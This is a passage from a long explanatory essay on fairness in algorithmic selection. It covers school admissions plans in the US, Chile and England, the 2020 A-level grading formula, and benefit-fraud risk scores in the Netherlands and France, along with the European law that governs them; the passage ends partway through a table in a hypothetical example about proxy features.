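The tiers also brought in fewer low-income pupils than racial quotas would have, even though the city had designed them around disadvantage. This is probably because the places within each tier go to the highest scorers, who tend to come from its better-off families. Chicago Policy Review's *Less Qualified and Less Diverse* describes the plan as failing to increase racial diversity at all. That overstates the result, since a plan can increase diversity even if it does so inefficiently.

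Ellison and Pathak found that some other neutral plans would work better than Chicago's, depending on the school's surroundings and its target share of minority pupils. None could restore the earlier shares without a substantial loss of efficiency. But their measure counts any avoidable fall in entrance scores as a loss. Someone who thinks that 800 points from a child in a struggling area show as much ability as 850 from a child in a comfortable one would see part of that fall as a correction. The study shows that neighbourhood is a poor proxy for race, but this matters less to a district that cares about neighbourhood disadvantage for its own sake.

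### Neutral rules with racial aims

Kennedy's opinion did not settle the harder case of a district that adopts a rule because of the racial mix it will produce, even though the rule never mentions a pupil's race. Fairfax County, Virginia, did something like this in 2020 at Thomas Jefferson High School for Science and Technology, one of the most selective public schools in the country.

The county dropped the entrance tests and reserved places at the school for the top 1.5% of pupils in each public middle school. Applicants for the other places could gain credit for being poor, learning English, having special educational needs or attending a middle school that had sent few pupils before. Staff read the applications without knowing an applicant's name, race or sex. In the first year, the Asian American share of offers fell from about 73% to 54%.

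A group of parents sued, arguing that board members had wanted fewer Asian American pupils. A district judge agreed with them in 2022, but a federal appeals court reversed the decision in 2023. The majority of the appeals judges compared the 54% with the Asian American share of applicants, about 49%, and saw no disadvantage. The dissenting judge compared it with the results under the old rules.

Both calculations are correct, but comparing offers with applicants shows how a group fares under the new rule, while comparing the new results with the old ones shows how the change affected that group. When the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2024, Justice Samuel Alito criticised the appeals court majority's comparison in a dissent that Justice Clarence Thomas joined. He imagined a school where 15% of pupils are Black but 10 of the 12 basketball players are. The coach is told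 that the team has too many Black players, and drops five of them under a neutral pretext. Black pupils would still hold 42% of the places, far above their share of the school, so Alito argued that nobody would have grounds for complaint under the appeals court's reasoning.

His example is a good objection to that test, because deliberately trying to reduce a group's share isn't harmless just because the group started ahead. It is less useful for judging what happened in Fairfax, because the coach removes good players for a made-up reason, while a county can sincerely think that a child who came top of a weak middle school deserves a place. The result also depends on whether the old test was a fair starting point, which is part of the dispute.

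Boston suspended the entrance exam for its three exam schools during the pandemic. It filled a fifth of the places by grades across the city and the rest by grades within each postcode. White students' share of places fell from about 40% to 31% and Asian students' share from 21% to 18%. Another appeals court upheld the plan in December 2023, partly because both groups' shares of places were still larger than their shares of the city's school-age children. The Supreme Court declined to hear that case too, in December 2024, again over a dissent by Alito and Thomas. Justice Neil Gorsuch shared some of their concerns but noted that Boston had already replaced the plan with a system based on tiers of census tracts, much like Chicago's.

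Both judgments are final. But refusing to hear a case does not mean endorsing the lower court's decision, so the appeals rulings bind federal courts only in their own regions, and a court elsewhere could still adopt Alito's view.

### Federal policy on proxies and unequal effects

In July 2025 the Justice Department took a position close to Alito's in guidance for organisations that receive federal money. Under the guidance, a neutral criterion is an unlawful proxy if an institution chooses it because it correlates with race or another protected trait, or uses it to favour a group. Examples include recruiting in particular areas because of their racial composition, and asking applicants about "lived experience" to learn their race. This is hard to reconcile with Kennedy's list, which allowed districts to use targeted recruitment and to consider neighbourhood demographics when drawing attendance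 zones. The guidance can't overrule Kennedy's opinion or the two appeals courts, and it describes its recommended practices as non-binding, but a district that ignores it risks an investigation and the loss of federal funds.

The department's account of proxy discrimination, one of those Tschantz compares, relies mainly on intention. Two cities could therefore use identical tiers and admit the same children, but only the city whose officials had written that they wanted more Black pupils would be breaking the law. This gives officials a reason to leave their aims out of the minutes, which makes it harder for the public to learn why a feature is in the formula.

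In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations without public comment, as HHS did the following July. Each funding department has its own Title VI regulations, so neither move changed the Education Department's, which matter most for schools. The moves had little effect on parents' ability to sue, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 2001 that private individuals can't sue to enforce the disparate-impact rules.

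The Justice Department's Title VI regulations and the 2025 guidance are consistent because both make intent decisive. The regulations no longer cover an entrance test that keeps out most Black applicants unless someone intended that result. The guidance treats replacing the test as suspect if the district does so to admit more Black applicants.

### The case for Chile's lottery

A 2015 law in Chile removed past grades from most decisions about school places. It covers public schools and private schools that receive state subsidies, and the government introduced it in stages from 2016, according to 24horas' *El esfuerzo importa y el mérito vale* (2026). Families rank schools on a national website, and software assigns places by deferred acceptance. At a crowded school, siblings of current pupils have priority, followed by pupils from poor families until they make up 15% of the school, then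 children of staff and former pupils. A random number decides between the rest. The system ignores distance, and some families complain that children from far away get into a school their own child could walk to.

The *Informe de Recomendaciones* (Mesa Técnica Sistema de Admisión Escolar, 2025), written by a panel of twelve experts that the government and the Senate convened, makes the case for the system. Selecting younger pupils was already illegal before 2015, but schools still did it, by grades and by family background, and subsidised private schools did it most. The system moved the decision from schools to a central procedure. For the 2025 school year, 53% of 473,482 applicants got their first choice, and 74% got one of their choices. The panel agreed unanimously that the system prevents arbitrary discrimination and that outsiders can reproduce its results.

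The lottery's supporters also hoped it would make schools more socially mixed, but it has not. The panel attributes the continuing segregation mostly to where families live and which schools they prefer. A procedure that follows families' preferences can't mix pupils whose parents apply to different schools, so the case for the lottery now depends more on equal treatment than on integration.

### The complaint that the lottery ignores effort

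Many families of strong pupils object to equal treatment in admissions. In a 2024 survey that the panel cites, 61% of Chileans supported selection by merit at academically demanding schools, and 24% opposed it. The law lets such schools fill up to 30% of their places with applicants whose grades were in the top fifth at their previous school, but the number of schools using this exception fell from 36 in 2020 to 4 in 2024.

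*Sistema de Admisión Escolar* (2025), from the think tank Libertad y Desarrollo (LyD), quantifies the complaint. Among applicants to the first year of secondary school, 47% of those with top-fifth grades got their first choice, compared with 56% of the others. LyD acknowledges that pupils with top grades apply to more popular schools. At each of those schools they have the same chance as anyone else without priority, so the gap doesn't mean that the lottery is biased against them. People who think that hard work should earn a better chance will object to this equal treatment.

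LyD's figures also show that the tie-break decides many applications. Of the applicants whose first choice was an oversubscribed school, 39% met none of the priority criteria. Including poor pupils who applied to schools that LyD estimates had already reached their 15% threshold raises the share to 85%.

Critics also argue that ending selection has damaged learning, a claim that LyD (2026) makes in support of the present reform. Results at the most demanding schools have fallen, but that would happen if those schools admitted fewer strong pupils, even if nobody learned less. The panel cites a more worrying finding, that fewer pupils from state-funded schools now reach the top tenth in university entrance tests. Moving pupils between state-funded schools wouldn't by itself cause that. However, the pandemic closed schools during the same period, so the decline can't all be attributed to admissions.

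### A lottery without random numbers

The critics' first success was the budget law for 2025, which suspended the random procedure for one year. The education ministry instead ranked tied applicants by a formula that combined the child's national identity number with the school's code. The decree published in Diario Oficial (2025) quotes the Royal Spanish Academy's dictionary to define "random".

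The formula's advantage over a draw is that anyone who knows the two numbers can check the result. Poblete reports in *¿Fin de la tómbola?* that the ministry wanted the process to be traceable. The formula rewards merit no more than a draw does, since children do not earn their identity numbers, and LyD called the change cosmetic. Chile issues identity numbers roughly in sequence, so unless the formula scrambles them well, the order could depend partly on when a child was born or arrived in the country, a risk that a draw avoids.

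The suspension covered only 2026 admissions. UDD (2026), a survey paper from the Universidad del Desarrollo, describes the random system as in force again in July 2026.

### The 2026 bill

President José Antonio Kast's government took office in March 2026 and in June sent Congress a bill to let popular schools choose some of their pupils. The education minister, María Paz Arzola, had run LyD's education research and sat on the expert panel that praised the central system. She can consistently accept the matching procedure and want it to use different personal features.

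The bill calls its method "mutual choice". The *Informe Financiero* (2026) from Dipres, Chile's budget office, lists what a school could consider if it had more applicants than places the year before, including the family's commitment to the school's educational project, the child's past attendance, attendance at information meetings, special aptitudes and distance from home. Schools could use grades from the seventh year, when pupils are about 12. They could not ask about a family's economic circumstances, and would have to reserve 20% of places for pupils from poor families and 10% for pupils with disabilities or permanent special needs.

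Past attendance and grades are at least partly the child's own doing, but it is parents who go to information meetings, which is easier with a car and regular working hours. A school that ranks families by meeting attendance is therefore partly ranking them by their means. How much the quotas limit the damage depends on what they are a percentage of. The budget office describes them as shares of total enrolment, so pupils already at the school could count. El Pingüino's *Sistema de Admisión Escolar* (2026) reports a stricter version in October, with places reserved in each class.

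As first drafted, the bill let schools choose pupils themselves before the lottery filled the remaining places. Cooperativa's *Gobierno lanza reforma al SAE para que familias "puedan elegir la educación"* (2026) reported experts' concern that the country would have two admission systems. The government changed this in July. According to Dipres' *Informe Financiero Complementario* (2026), schools would now send the ministry a list of the pupils they prioritise, and the central system would assign places using families' rankings. Any criteria schools add would have to be objective, verifiable and relevant to their educational project. Families who don't get priority could ask for a signed report on the criteria and how the school weighed them.

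These amendments turn a separate route into a priority class within the existing system. They leave little role for chance, though, because a school's priority list can be as long as its number of places. The lottery affects admission only at popular schools, and it could largely disappear at any of them that opts in.

The lower house passed the bill on 5 August by 111 votes to 28, according to La Prensa Austral's *Cámara de Diputados aprobó la reforma al Sistema de Admisión Escolar* (2026). The Senate's education committee approved it in general on 21 October and sent it to the full Senate. The 2015 rules remain the law until the Senate acts.

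### England's list of forbidden criteria

England lets each school's admission authority choose its own criteria, as the Chilean bill would, but its School Admissions Code bans many. Under the 2021 edition, schools can't rank children by reports of their past behaviour, attendance, attitude or achievement. They can't consider parents' jobs, income, education or marital status, with narrow exceptions such as priority for the children of staff. They also can't consider children's hobbies or gifts to the school, or hold interviews except for boarding places.

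| Feature | Chile, 2015 law | Chile, 2026 bill (popular schools that opt in) | England's Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past grades | A few demanding schools, for up to 30% of places | Allowed from the seventh year | Forbidden |
| Past attendance | Not used | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Commitment to the school's ethos | Not used | Allowed | Schools can't ask for a pledge of practical support |
| Distance from home | Not used | Allowed | Allowed and common |
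| Family poverty | Priority up to 15% of pupils | 20% quota | Schools may give priority to pupils who attract extra funding |

The list doesn't exclude merit entirely. England's 163 grammar schools select by their own entrance tests, some other schools may take up to a tenth of their pupils by aptitude in subjects such as music, and faith schools may consider religious observance. These exceptions are specific, and a new school can't claim them just because it values ability.

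A list of banned criteria is easy to check, and parents can complain to an independent adjudicator if a school breaks it. But it stops only the criteria it names, so wealth can still affect admission through distance from the school. Chile's amended bill instead requires a school to justify each criterion it adds, much as the Final Rule does for kidneys, but officials must then judge hundreds of justifications.

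### The grades of 2020

England's pupils faced a different objection about merit in 2020, when the pandemic led the government to cancel exams. Universities still needed A-level grades, which largely determine who gets a place. Teachers submitted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject from strongest to weakest. The exam regulator, Ofqual, expected the teachers' grades to be generous, so for most classes it used only the ranking and calculated how many of each grade the school should get:

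*P* = *C* + *r*(*q* − *p*)

*C* is the share of the school's recent pupils who got a given grade in the subject. *q* is the share predicted for this year's pupils from their earlier exam results, *p* is the same prediction for the recent pupils, and *r* is the proportion of this year's pupils with earlier results on record. Suppose 10% of a school's recent pupils got an A, and earlier results predict 15% for this year's pupils and 10% for the recent ones. If *r* is 0.8, the school's share of As this year is 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 14%. In a class of 50, the top seven pupils get an A, and the eighth gets a B regardless of the quality of her work.

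On 13 August pupils learned that about 39% of their teachers' A-level grades had been lowered. The calculation could be reasonably accurate for a whole school and still be impossible to justify to an individual pupil, because other people's results limited the grade she could get, whatever she did. If a school had an ordinary intake and no recent top grades, even its best pupil could not get one. More data on past years would have improved the forecast without answering this objection. A kidney patient's EPTS score is also a prediction from other people's outcomes, but pupils see their grades as earned, and nobody sees expected survival that way.

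The formula also treated schools unequally. It was unreliable for small classes, so Ofqual used teachers' grades alone for groups of five or fewer and gave those grades some weight in groups of up to about 15. Private schools teach more of these small groups. Their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2.0 at comprehensive schools.

Chile's demanding schools and Fairfax County also take account of a pupil's school, but by comparing each child with classmates who had the same teaching, so a pupil at a weak school can earn a place by doing well there. Ofqual ranked pupils within schools too, then used the school's past results to decide which grade each rank received.

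After four days of protests, ministers gave every pupil the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. The regulator had been right that teachers' grades were generous, since the share of A and A* grades rose to about 38%, from 25% the year before. Many more pupils met the conditions of their university offers, and the government lifted its cap on student numbers so universities could take them.

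## Scores that select benefit claimants for investigation

Benefit agencies have scored claimants for years, mostly without telling them, whereas pupils in England found out about Ofqual's formula within days and protests ended it. A high score makes it more likely that an inspector will ask for bank statements, visit the claimant's home or demand money back.

### How an agency builds a score

The agency first chooses an outcome to predict. Agencies usually predict errors rather than fraud, because fraud requires intent, which is hard to prove, but people still call the result a fraud score. The Dutch government once told parliament that its childcare-benefit model indicated the likelihood of fraud. It later apologised in a letter to the lower house and said that the model pointed only to incorrect applications.

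The agency then needs past cases with known outcomes. Data scientists call these outcomes labels. Software looks for features that are more common in the cases with errors and turns them into weights or branching rules. It uses these to score everyone now receiving the benefit, and inspectors start with the highest scores.

Past investigations are a convenient source of labels because inspectors have already recorded their findings. But someone chose whom to investigate, and that choice can distort the labels. Suppose a council pays a benefit to 1,000 households in each of two districts, Northgate and Southgate, and 10% of claims in each contain an error. Inspectors have checked 400 files in Northgate and 100 in Southgate. The table shows what the software would find under different assumptions.

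| How inspectors chose files, and which files the software uses | Errors in Northgate | Errors in Southgate |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice within each district; checked files only | 40 of 400 (10%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Random choice within each district; unchecked files count as correct | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Tip-offs in Northgate, random choice in Southgate; checked files only | 80 of 400 (20%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |

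Treating unchecked files as clean distorts the scores, and so does mixing cases that looked suspicious with cases picked by chance. Checking one district more heavily doesn't distort them by itself, as the first row shows. Either mistake gives Northgate higher scores, so inspectors go there more often, and their findings become labels for the next model. If unchecked files still count as clean, the gap between the districts can then widen even though nobody's behaviour has changed.

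The remedy is to check some files at random. France's family benefits agency, CNAF, did this for the score it introduced in January 2026. According to CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), the agency used 12,000 randomly chosen files that inspectors had checked for a yearly survey of payment errors. CNAF also keeps the model fixed for several years, so the checks that the score prompts don't feed back into it. Random selection can't remove every bias, because inspectors may search some homes more thoroughly than others, or forgive a late form from one family and record an error for another.

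### Nationality in the Dutch childcare benefit

About 583,000 Dutch households were receiving help with childcare costs when the country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reported on the system in July 2020. The tax administration's benefits office took applicants' nationality from the population register and used it in three ways. The authority's English statement, *Methods used by Dutch Tax Administration unlawful and discriminatory*, explains them:

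- The office still held records of second nationalities for about 1.4 million people in May 2018, although a second passport has no bearing on the benefit.
- It used applicants' nationality when looking for organised fraud.
- It used nationality, recorded as Dutch or not Dutch, as an indicator in a system that automatically marked some applications as risky.

News reports tended to merge these findings. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020), for example, linked records of second passports to parents' chances of getting the allowance. But the risk model's indicator distinguished Dutch citizens from everyone else, so a Dutch parent with a Moroccan passport should have counted as Dutch. The office could still suspect such a parent in its other work.

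The benefits office may have used nationality as a proxy for residence status, because foreign parents qualify only if they live in the country lawfully. But most foreign parents are lawful residents. US officials used age as a proxy for heart disease in the kidney score because nobody had recorded heart disease, whereas Dutch officials could look up residence status. The authority found that the Dutch office didn't need nationality for this purpose.

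The model was only one cause of the scandal. For years officials had treated parents as fraudsters over small mistakes, such as a missing signature, and demanded back a whole year's benefit or more. Tens of thousands of families, many with foreign roots, got into debt, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Selecting the wrong people would have done much less harm if the worst consequence had been a letter asking for a receipt.

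According to a government letter to the Tweede Kamer (2021), use of the model ended in July 2020. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the finance minister €2.75 million over the nationality data (*Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). The following month, the government told the Tweede Kamer that the office no longer processed second nationalities, and processed first nationalities only where this was necessary and had a legal basis.

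### Rotterdam's 315 inputs

Rotterdam scored its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, according to a WIRED story that the Rainforest Journalism Fund republished. The Dutch tax office had used one feature it should have left out, but Rotterdam's model used nearly all the data the city had. Its 315 inputs included age, gender, language skills and family circumstances. Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* adds address, mental health history and hobbies. Other inputs were caseworkers' impressions of a person's motivation or appearance. For some of these, the software registered only whether the caseworker had written a comment, so praise and criticism had the same effect.

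*Rotterdam Risk Scores* explains that the model consisted of gradient-boosted decision trees. One tree might split people by whether they speak Dutch well, then split those who don't by whether they have children. Each new tree corrects some of the earlier trees' errors, and the score combines them all. Language might therefore matter a great deal for a young mother and hardly at all for an older man, so the city couldn't have published a simple list of weights.

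Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, and WIRED obtained the model and its training data through freedom-of-information requests and published a reconstruction in 2023. They could change one answer in a person's record and run the model again. Changing a man to a woman, or a fluent Dutch speaker to someone with poor Dutch, tended to raise the score. Language was partly a proxy for ethnicity, so the model could affect ethnic groups differently even if the city did not record ethnicity.

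Changing one feature in a claimant's record and comparing the two scores gives strong evidence of direct discrimination when that feature is a protected trait, since nothing else in the record differs. The test can't show how heavily investigations fall on a group in practice, because groups also differ in other features that affect their scores. In Rotterdam, for example, women and men differ in how many are raising children alone.

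The training cases were more than 12,000 past investigations, and officials had not picked them purely by chance. The number is close to France's 12,000, but Rotterdam's cases carried the inspectors' earlier suspicions with them. Nobody at the city had looked for the result. Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. (Amsterdam, as that title suggests, did test its own model at length.)

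Rotterdam stopped using the score in 2021, after outside auditors warned that some of the data could bias it and that residents had no way to find out whether the model had flagged them. Some flagged residents only had to show documents, but others had home visits in which investigators reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes to find out who lived there. Small errors sometimes led to large repayment demands or the loss of the whole benefit.

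### The French family-benefit score

CNAF has scored recipients of family and housing benefits since 2010. Amnesty International's *France* (2024) describes the score as a number between zero and one. CNAF refused for years to publish the version in use, although the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained older code in 2023. On 15 January 2026, CNAF published the code of its new model, so outsiders can now see how much each feature affects the score.

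The model estimates the chance that a household has been overpaid by at least €600 in total, over at least six months. It uses logistic regression, which multiplies a household's odds by a fixed number, the odds ratio, for each feature:

*p* / (1 − *p*) = *b* × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ

Here *p* is the estimated chance, *b* is the odds for a household in the reference category on every feature, and each *r* is an odds ratio. There are two sets of ratios because France began filling in claimants' income returns automatically in 2025, which should prevent many mistakes. Until March 2027 the score combines both sets, according to how many of the past 24 months fall before the change and how many after. The table gives some examples, with the share of households in the random sample that had such an overpayment.

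| Feature | Ratio before pre-filled returns | Ratio after | Share overpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity bonus (a top-up to low pay) above €250 a month | 2.7 | 2.6 | 42% |
| Benefits above €1,400 a month in total | 1.9 | 2.9 | 33% |
| Child over 19 at home | 1.5 | 2.1 | 32% |
| Partner without work | 1.3 | 1.3 | 29% |
| Both partners working | 0.8 | 0.8 | 8% |
| Professional guardian handles the claim | 0.3 | 0.3 | 6% |

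Suppose the reference household has a 5% chance of a large overpayment, so its odds are 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Another household differs only in that one partner has no work, the activity bonus is €300 a month, and total benefits are €800, which has a ratio of 1.5. Under the earlier set of ratios, its odds are 0.053 × 1.3 × 2.7 × 1.5, or about 0.28, which is a 22% chance. Together the three features more than quadruple the risk, although none looks decisive alone.

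CNAF says it kept a sensitive feature only if something in the benefit regulations could explain its link with overpayments. A child's age met this rule, because entitlement changes as children grow up and start earning, but the claimant's sex and address did not. Nationality would have met it, since foreigners face extra conditions, but CNAF removed it as too sensitive. CNAF also excluded data on behaviour, such as how often people log in or phone, and records of earlier checks and disputes. CNAF's rule for sensitive features is better than Rotterdam's apparent practice of trying whatever was in the database. It is similar to OPTN's approach, which ties each feature in the kidney ranking to a permitted purpose.

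Critics have concentrated on poverty and disability. *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (La Quadrature du Net, 2026) lists low income and disability benefits among the factors that raise a household's score. The claim about disability benefits seems to describe earlier versions of the algorithm. CNAF considered these benefits admissible for the new model but dropped them because they didn't improve the prediction.

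The complaint about income still holds, although income itself is only part of the reason. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), a brief to France's highest administrative court, an income between 0.6 and 1.5 times the minimum wage raises the odds by 10%, while an income of twice the minimum wage cuts them by half or more. Most of the extra weight on poorer households comes from the benefits they receive, which depend on income. CNAF replies that this is unavoidable in a system of means-tested benefits. It adds that the score puts less emphasis on households with no income, since they have less to misreport, and that random checks would reach them more often.

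Part of the effect comes from the choice of outcome. A household on €150 a month would have to be overpaid by two-thirds of its benefit to reach €600 in six months, while one on €1,400 would have to be overpaid by only about 7%. Defining the outcome as a share of the benefit would select different families. When members of CNAF's ethics committee asked what a threshold of €1,000 would do, the agency answered that finding out would require building a new model, which it considered disproportionate. It also chose to predict only overpayments, on the grounds that 60% of them remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 10% of underpayments. This is a sensible use of inspectors' time, but it means families the state owes money don't get priority for a check.

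### The case at the Conseil d'État

In October 2024, fifteen organisations asked the Conseil d'État to end the scoring, and by January 2026 the coalition had grown to 25. La Quadrature du Net's *Application instituting proceedings* (2024) relied on both data protection and discrimination law. French law gives the coalition more grounds for a challenge than British law would, because it protects people whose economic situation makes them particularly vulnerable, in addition to covering grounds such as sex, age and family situation.

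CNAF and the coalition disagree more about how a feature is used than about the feature itself. CNAF argues that it needs facts about income and family to calculate what people are due, so using them can't be direct discrimination. The coalition answers that calculating a benefit from the number of children harms nobody, while selecting parents for investigation because they have children treats them worse. The coalition has the better argument on this point, because a reason for using a feature in one procedure doesn't automatically justify using it in another. CNAF would have to show separately that using these facts to select people for investigation is justified.

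Indirect discrimination is a separate claim. The coalition obtained a 2025 study by CNAF's own statisticians that compares the households with the top 5% of scores with all recipients. According to the coalition, three groups were over-represented in the top 5%: lone parents, especially women; households with a claimant or partner from outside the European Union; and families receiving the allowance for a disabled child. The model does not use sex, nationality or that allowance. CNAF told the court that the study was not reliable or significant, although it covered every recipient in 2024.

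The Défenseur des droits, France's official equality watchdog, sided with the coalition on discrimination in October 2025, according to the trade union federation Solidaires. The coalition wants the Conseil d'État to refer the dispute to the EU's Court of Justice. Syndicat des avocats de France's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026) says that written arguments were due to close at the end of January and that a hearing was expected in the spring. There seems to be no public report of a ruling yet.

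Scores used in Sweden and Denmark have drawn similar complaints. In 2024 the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* reported that a Swedish score for checking parents' claims for days off with sick children disproportionately picked women, people with foreign backgrounds and people on low incomes. *Coded Injustice* (2024), a report on Denmark's benefits agency, describes one model that uses unusual living arrangements as a sign of an undeclared partner and another that uses ties to countries outside the European Economic Area.

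### What European law allows

Secrecy was the main problem in the Dutch case about SyRI, a system for finding benefit and tax fraud. The law behind it let public bodies combine 17 categories of data, including records on work, housing, debts and education. Officials used it in poorer neighbourhoods. The state wouldn't disclose the risk model or its indicators. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

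The court accepted fighting fraud as a legitimate aim and didn't prohibit risk scores. It objected that nobody outside the government could check how this one worked or whether it discriminated against people in poor or immigrant districts. By that standard, CNAF improved its legal position considerably when it published its code.

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing certain sensitive data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Some exceptions cover social security law and important public interests, so an agency may hold medical records to pay a disability benefit. Article 9 doesn't list nationality, sex, age or income. The Dutch authority therefore based its fine on the more general rule that a public body may process personal data only if its task requires this. That rule can exclude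 harmful features that Article 9 doesn't list, but someone has to argue in each case about whether the feature is necessary.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions include decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Agencies say that the article doesn't apply because an inspector decides whether to open a check. But in December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, that calculating a score can itself be the decision if whoever receives it relies on it heavily.

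French evidence is mixed on how freely inspectors decide whom to check. CNAF's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d'un groupe de travail du comité d'éthique* (2025) records that, under the previous model, inspectors left 37% of files with a score of 0.9 or more unchecked for at least a year, but checked nearly all the files in the top 1%. These figures are compatible if many more than 1% of files score above 0.9. The inspector's freedom to decide therefore makes little practical difference to a household near the top of the list. CNAF's best reply is that a person still decides, after the check, whether the family owes anything. A court would have to weigh this against what the check involves, since a home visit affects a family more than a request for a payslip does.

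Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned social scoring, which means rating people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics in a way that leads to bad treatment. The ban applies only if that treatment is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour, or occurs in a context unrelated to the one in which the data arose. European Commission guidelines from the same month distinguish fraud scores that use data relevant to the benefit from those that use unrelated facts, such as a spouse's nationality or behaviour on social media. CNAF's rule of keeping to what the regulations can explain fits the first, permitted kind fairly well, but Rotterdam's use of hobbies would be much harder to defend.

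The Act also classes systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. Developers of these systems will have to control the quality of the data, document the system and make human oversight possible. Public bodies that use one will have to assess its effect on fundamental rights. An agency would be reading the Act narrowly if it argued that a score which only picks files for checking is not covered, because the purpose of the check is to find money to reclaim. CNAF may still fall outside the Act, because the Commission's guidelines on what counts as an AI system suggest that long-established methods such as logistic regression can fall outside the definition. An agency could therefore avoid the Act by choosing a simple model that people can read, but the GDPR and discrimination law would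 still apply.

The high-risk duties don't yet apply. They were due in August 2026, but an amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), postponed them. For uses such as public benefits, they now start on 2 December 2027, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to adapt systems they already had. The amendments also broaden the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This could help agencies such as CNAF, which plans to monitor how checks are distributed by sex, nationality and disability without using those facts in the score.

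### Limited staff, better targeting and human review

The agencies defend scoring mainly as a way to use scarce inspectors well. CNAF pays 13.8 million households based on what they declare about themselves, and its director, Nicolas Grivel, told the ethics committee that this exposes the system to errors and fraud (CNAF (2025)). Its staff carried out about 2.6 million checks in 2024. The score prompted only 166,000 of them, but these accounted for 46% of on-site inspections, the most intrusive kind.

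A shortage of inspectors justifies selecting people somehow, but it justifies using a particular feature only if that feature helps find errors. In CNAF's random sample, 18% of all households had a large overpayment, compared with 42% of those with an activity bonus above €250 a month. Selecting households by that feature alone would therefore find more than twice as many large overpayments per check as random selection would, and a score that combines 17 features should do at least as well.

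It is less convincing for fraud. CNAF classed only 7% of the score-led checks in 2024 as fraud, and it gives no equivalent figure for random checks. Its annual totals can't be used for the comparison because they cover every kind of check. The €508.8 million of fraud it reports for 2025 includes cases found through tip-offs and mismatches with other agencies' records.

CNAF has also said little about how well the whole score performs in use. Its *Séance du comité d'éthique sur les usages des données* (2025) reports that the new model did better than the old one in tests, in the share of files with large overpayments and in the amounts found, but gives no numbers. CNAF has promised to compare the score's results with those of random selection and of checking the households that receive most. The second comparison matters more, because a rule based on payments alone would need no facts about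 partners or children. Such systems can do worse in use than in tests. In Britain, about a third of the housing benefit claims that an automated system had marked as high-risk turned out to be wrong, the *Guardian* reported in 2024, compared with nearly two-thirds in the pilot.

Checks can also fall unevenly across groups when the hit rate is good. According to CNAF's figures, 31% of lone-parent households had a large overpayment, and they accounted for 27% of all such overpayments. This implies that lone parents head about 16% of households and were about twice as likely as others to have had a large overpayment (31% against around 16%). But under the previous model they made up 49% of the top 1% of scores, so they were about five times as likely as others to be in that group. This can happen even if the score is accurate, because inspectors who can check only the highest scores will mostly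 see people with several risk factors, as lone parents often have.

CNAF could make its checks fall less heavily on lone parents. If it checked 5% of households instead of 1%, lone parents' share of the checks would fall to between 40% and 43%, according to its working group, but more families of every kind would be checked. The agency could also hold a lottery in which a household's chance of a check is proportional to its estimated risk, much as West German medical schools once admitted applicants in proportion to their points. Lone parents would then be checked about twice as often as other households instead of five times as often, and households with low scores could still be checked. Inspectors would find fewer overpayments per visit. Some French deputies wanted to go further and proposed an amendment in the Assemblée nationale to make checks random unless officials had specific grounds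 to suspect fraud.

Human review is the weakest part of the defence, at least for people who have done nothing wrong, because an inspector can prevent a false repayment demand only after the family has gone through the investigation. CNAF suggests, more plausibly, that inspectors choosing files without a score might follow their own prejudices. But Rotterdam's example shows that a scoring model can learn such prejudices from past cases, so this argument is much stronger for a model trained on random checks.

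Members of CNAF's ethics committee suggested comparing targeted checks with a campaign to prevent mistakes. Pre-filled returns are already an attempt to prevent them, and the model for periods after their introduction uses 11 features instead of 17. Pre-filled returns also make many older checks unnecessary, and CNAF expects to move some of the inspectors who did those checks to ones that the score selects.

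## Why deleting a feature does not remove its influence

CNAF's score doesn't use sex or nationality, yet its critics say it still singles out lone mothers and households from outside the EU. This is possible because removing a feature from a score doesn't remove the other features correlated with it, which can act as proxies.

### An office that deletes the group label

A hypothetical benefits office has 1,000 claimants, half locals and half newcomers to the country. It records how many addresses each person has had in the past five years. Newcomers move more often because they tend to rent on short leases. The number of errors in a claim rises with the claimant's number of addresses, at the same rate in both groups.

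| Addresses | Risk of error | Locals | Locals with errors | Newcomers | Newcomers with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 350 | 35 | 150 | 15 |
| Two | 20% | 100 | 20 | 200 | 40 |
| Three or more | 40% | 50 | 20 | 150 | 60 |
| Total | | 500 | 75 | 500 | 115 |

Inspectors have been stricter with newcomers and have counted their harmless slips as errors, so the office's records show newcomers making twice as many errors as they really did. The office trains a score on these records and flags everyone whose recorded risk is at least 25%.

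At first the score uses the group label. Newcomers with two addresses have a recorded risk of 40%, so the office flags them. Locals with two addresses have a recorded risk of 20%, so it doesn't. After complaints, the office deletes the label and retrains the score on the same records. The score now groups together all 300 people with two addresses, who have 100 recorded errors among them, 20 from locals and 80 from newcomers. Their recorded risk is 33%, so the office flags all 300.

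| Score | Locals flagged | Of these, wrongly | Newcomers flagged | Of these, wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
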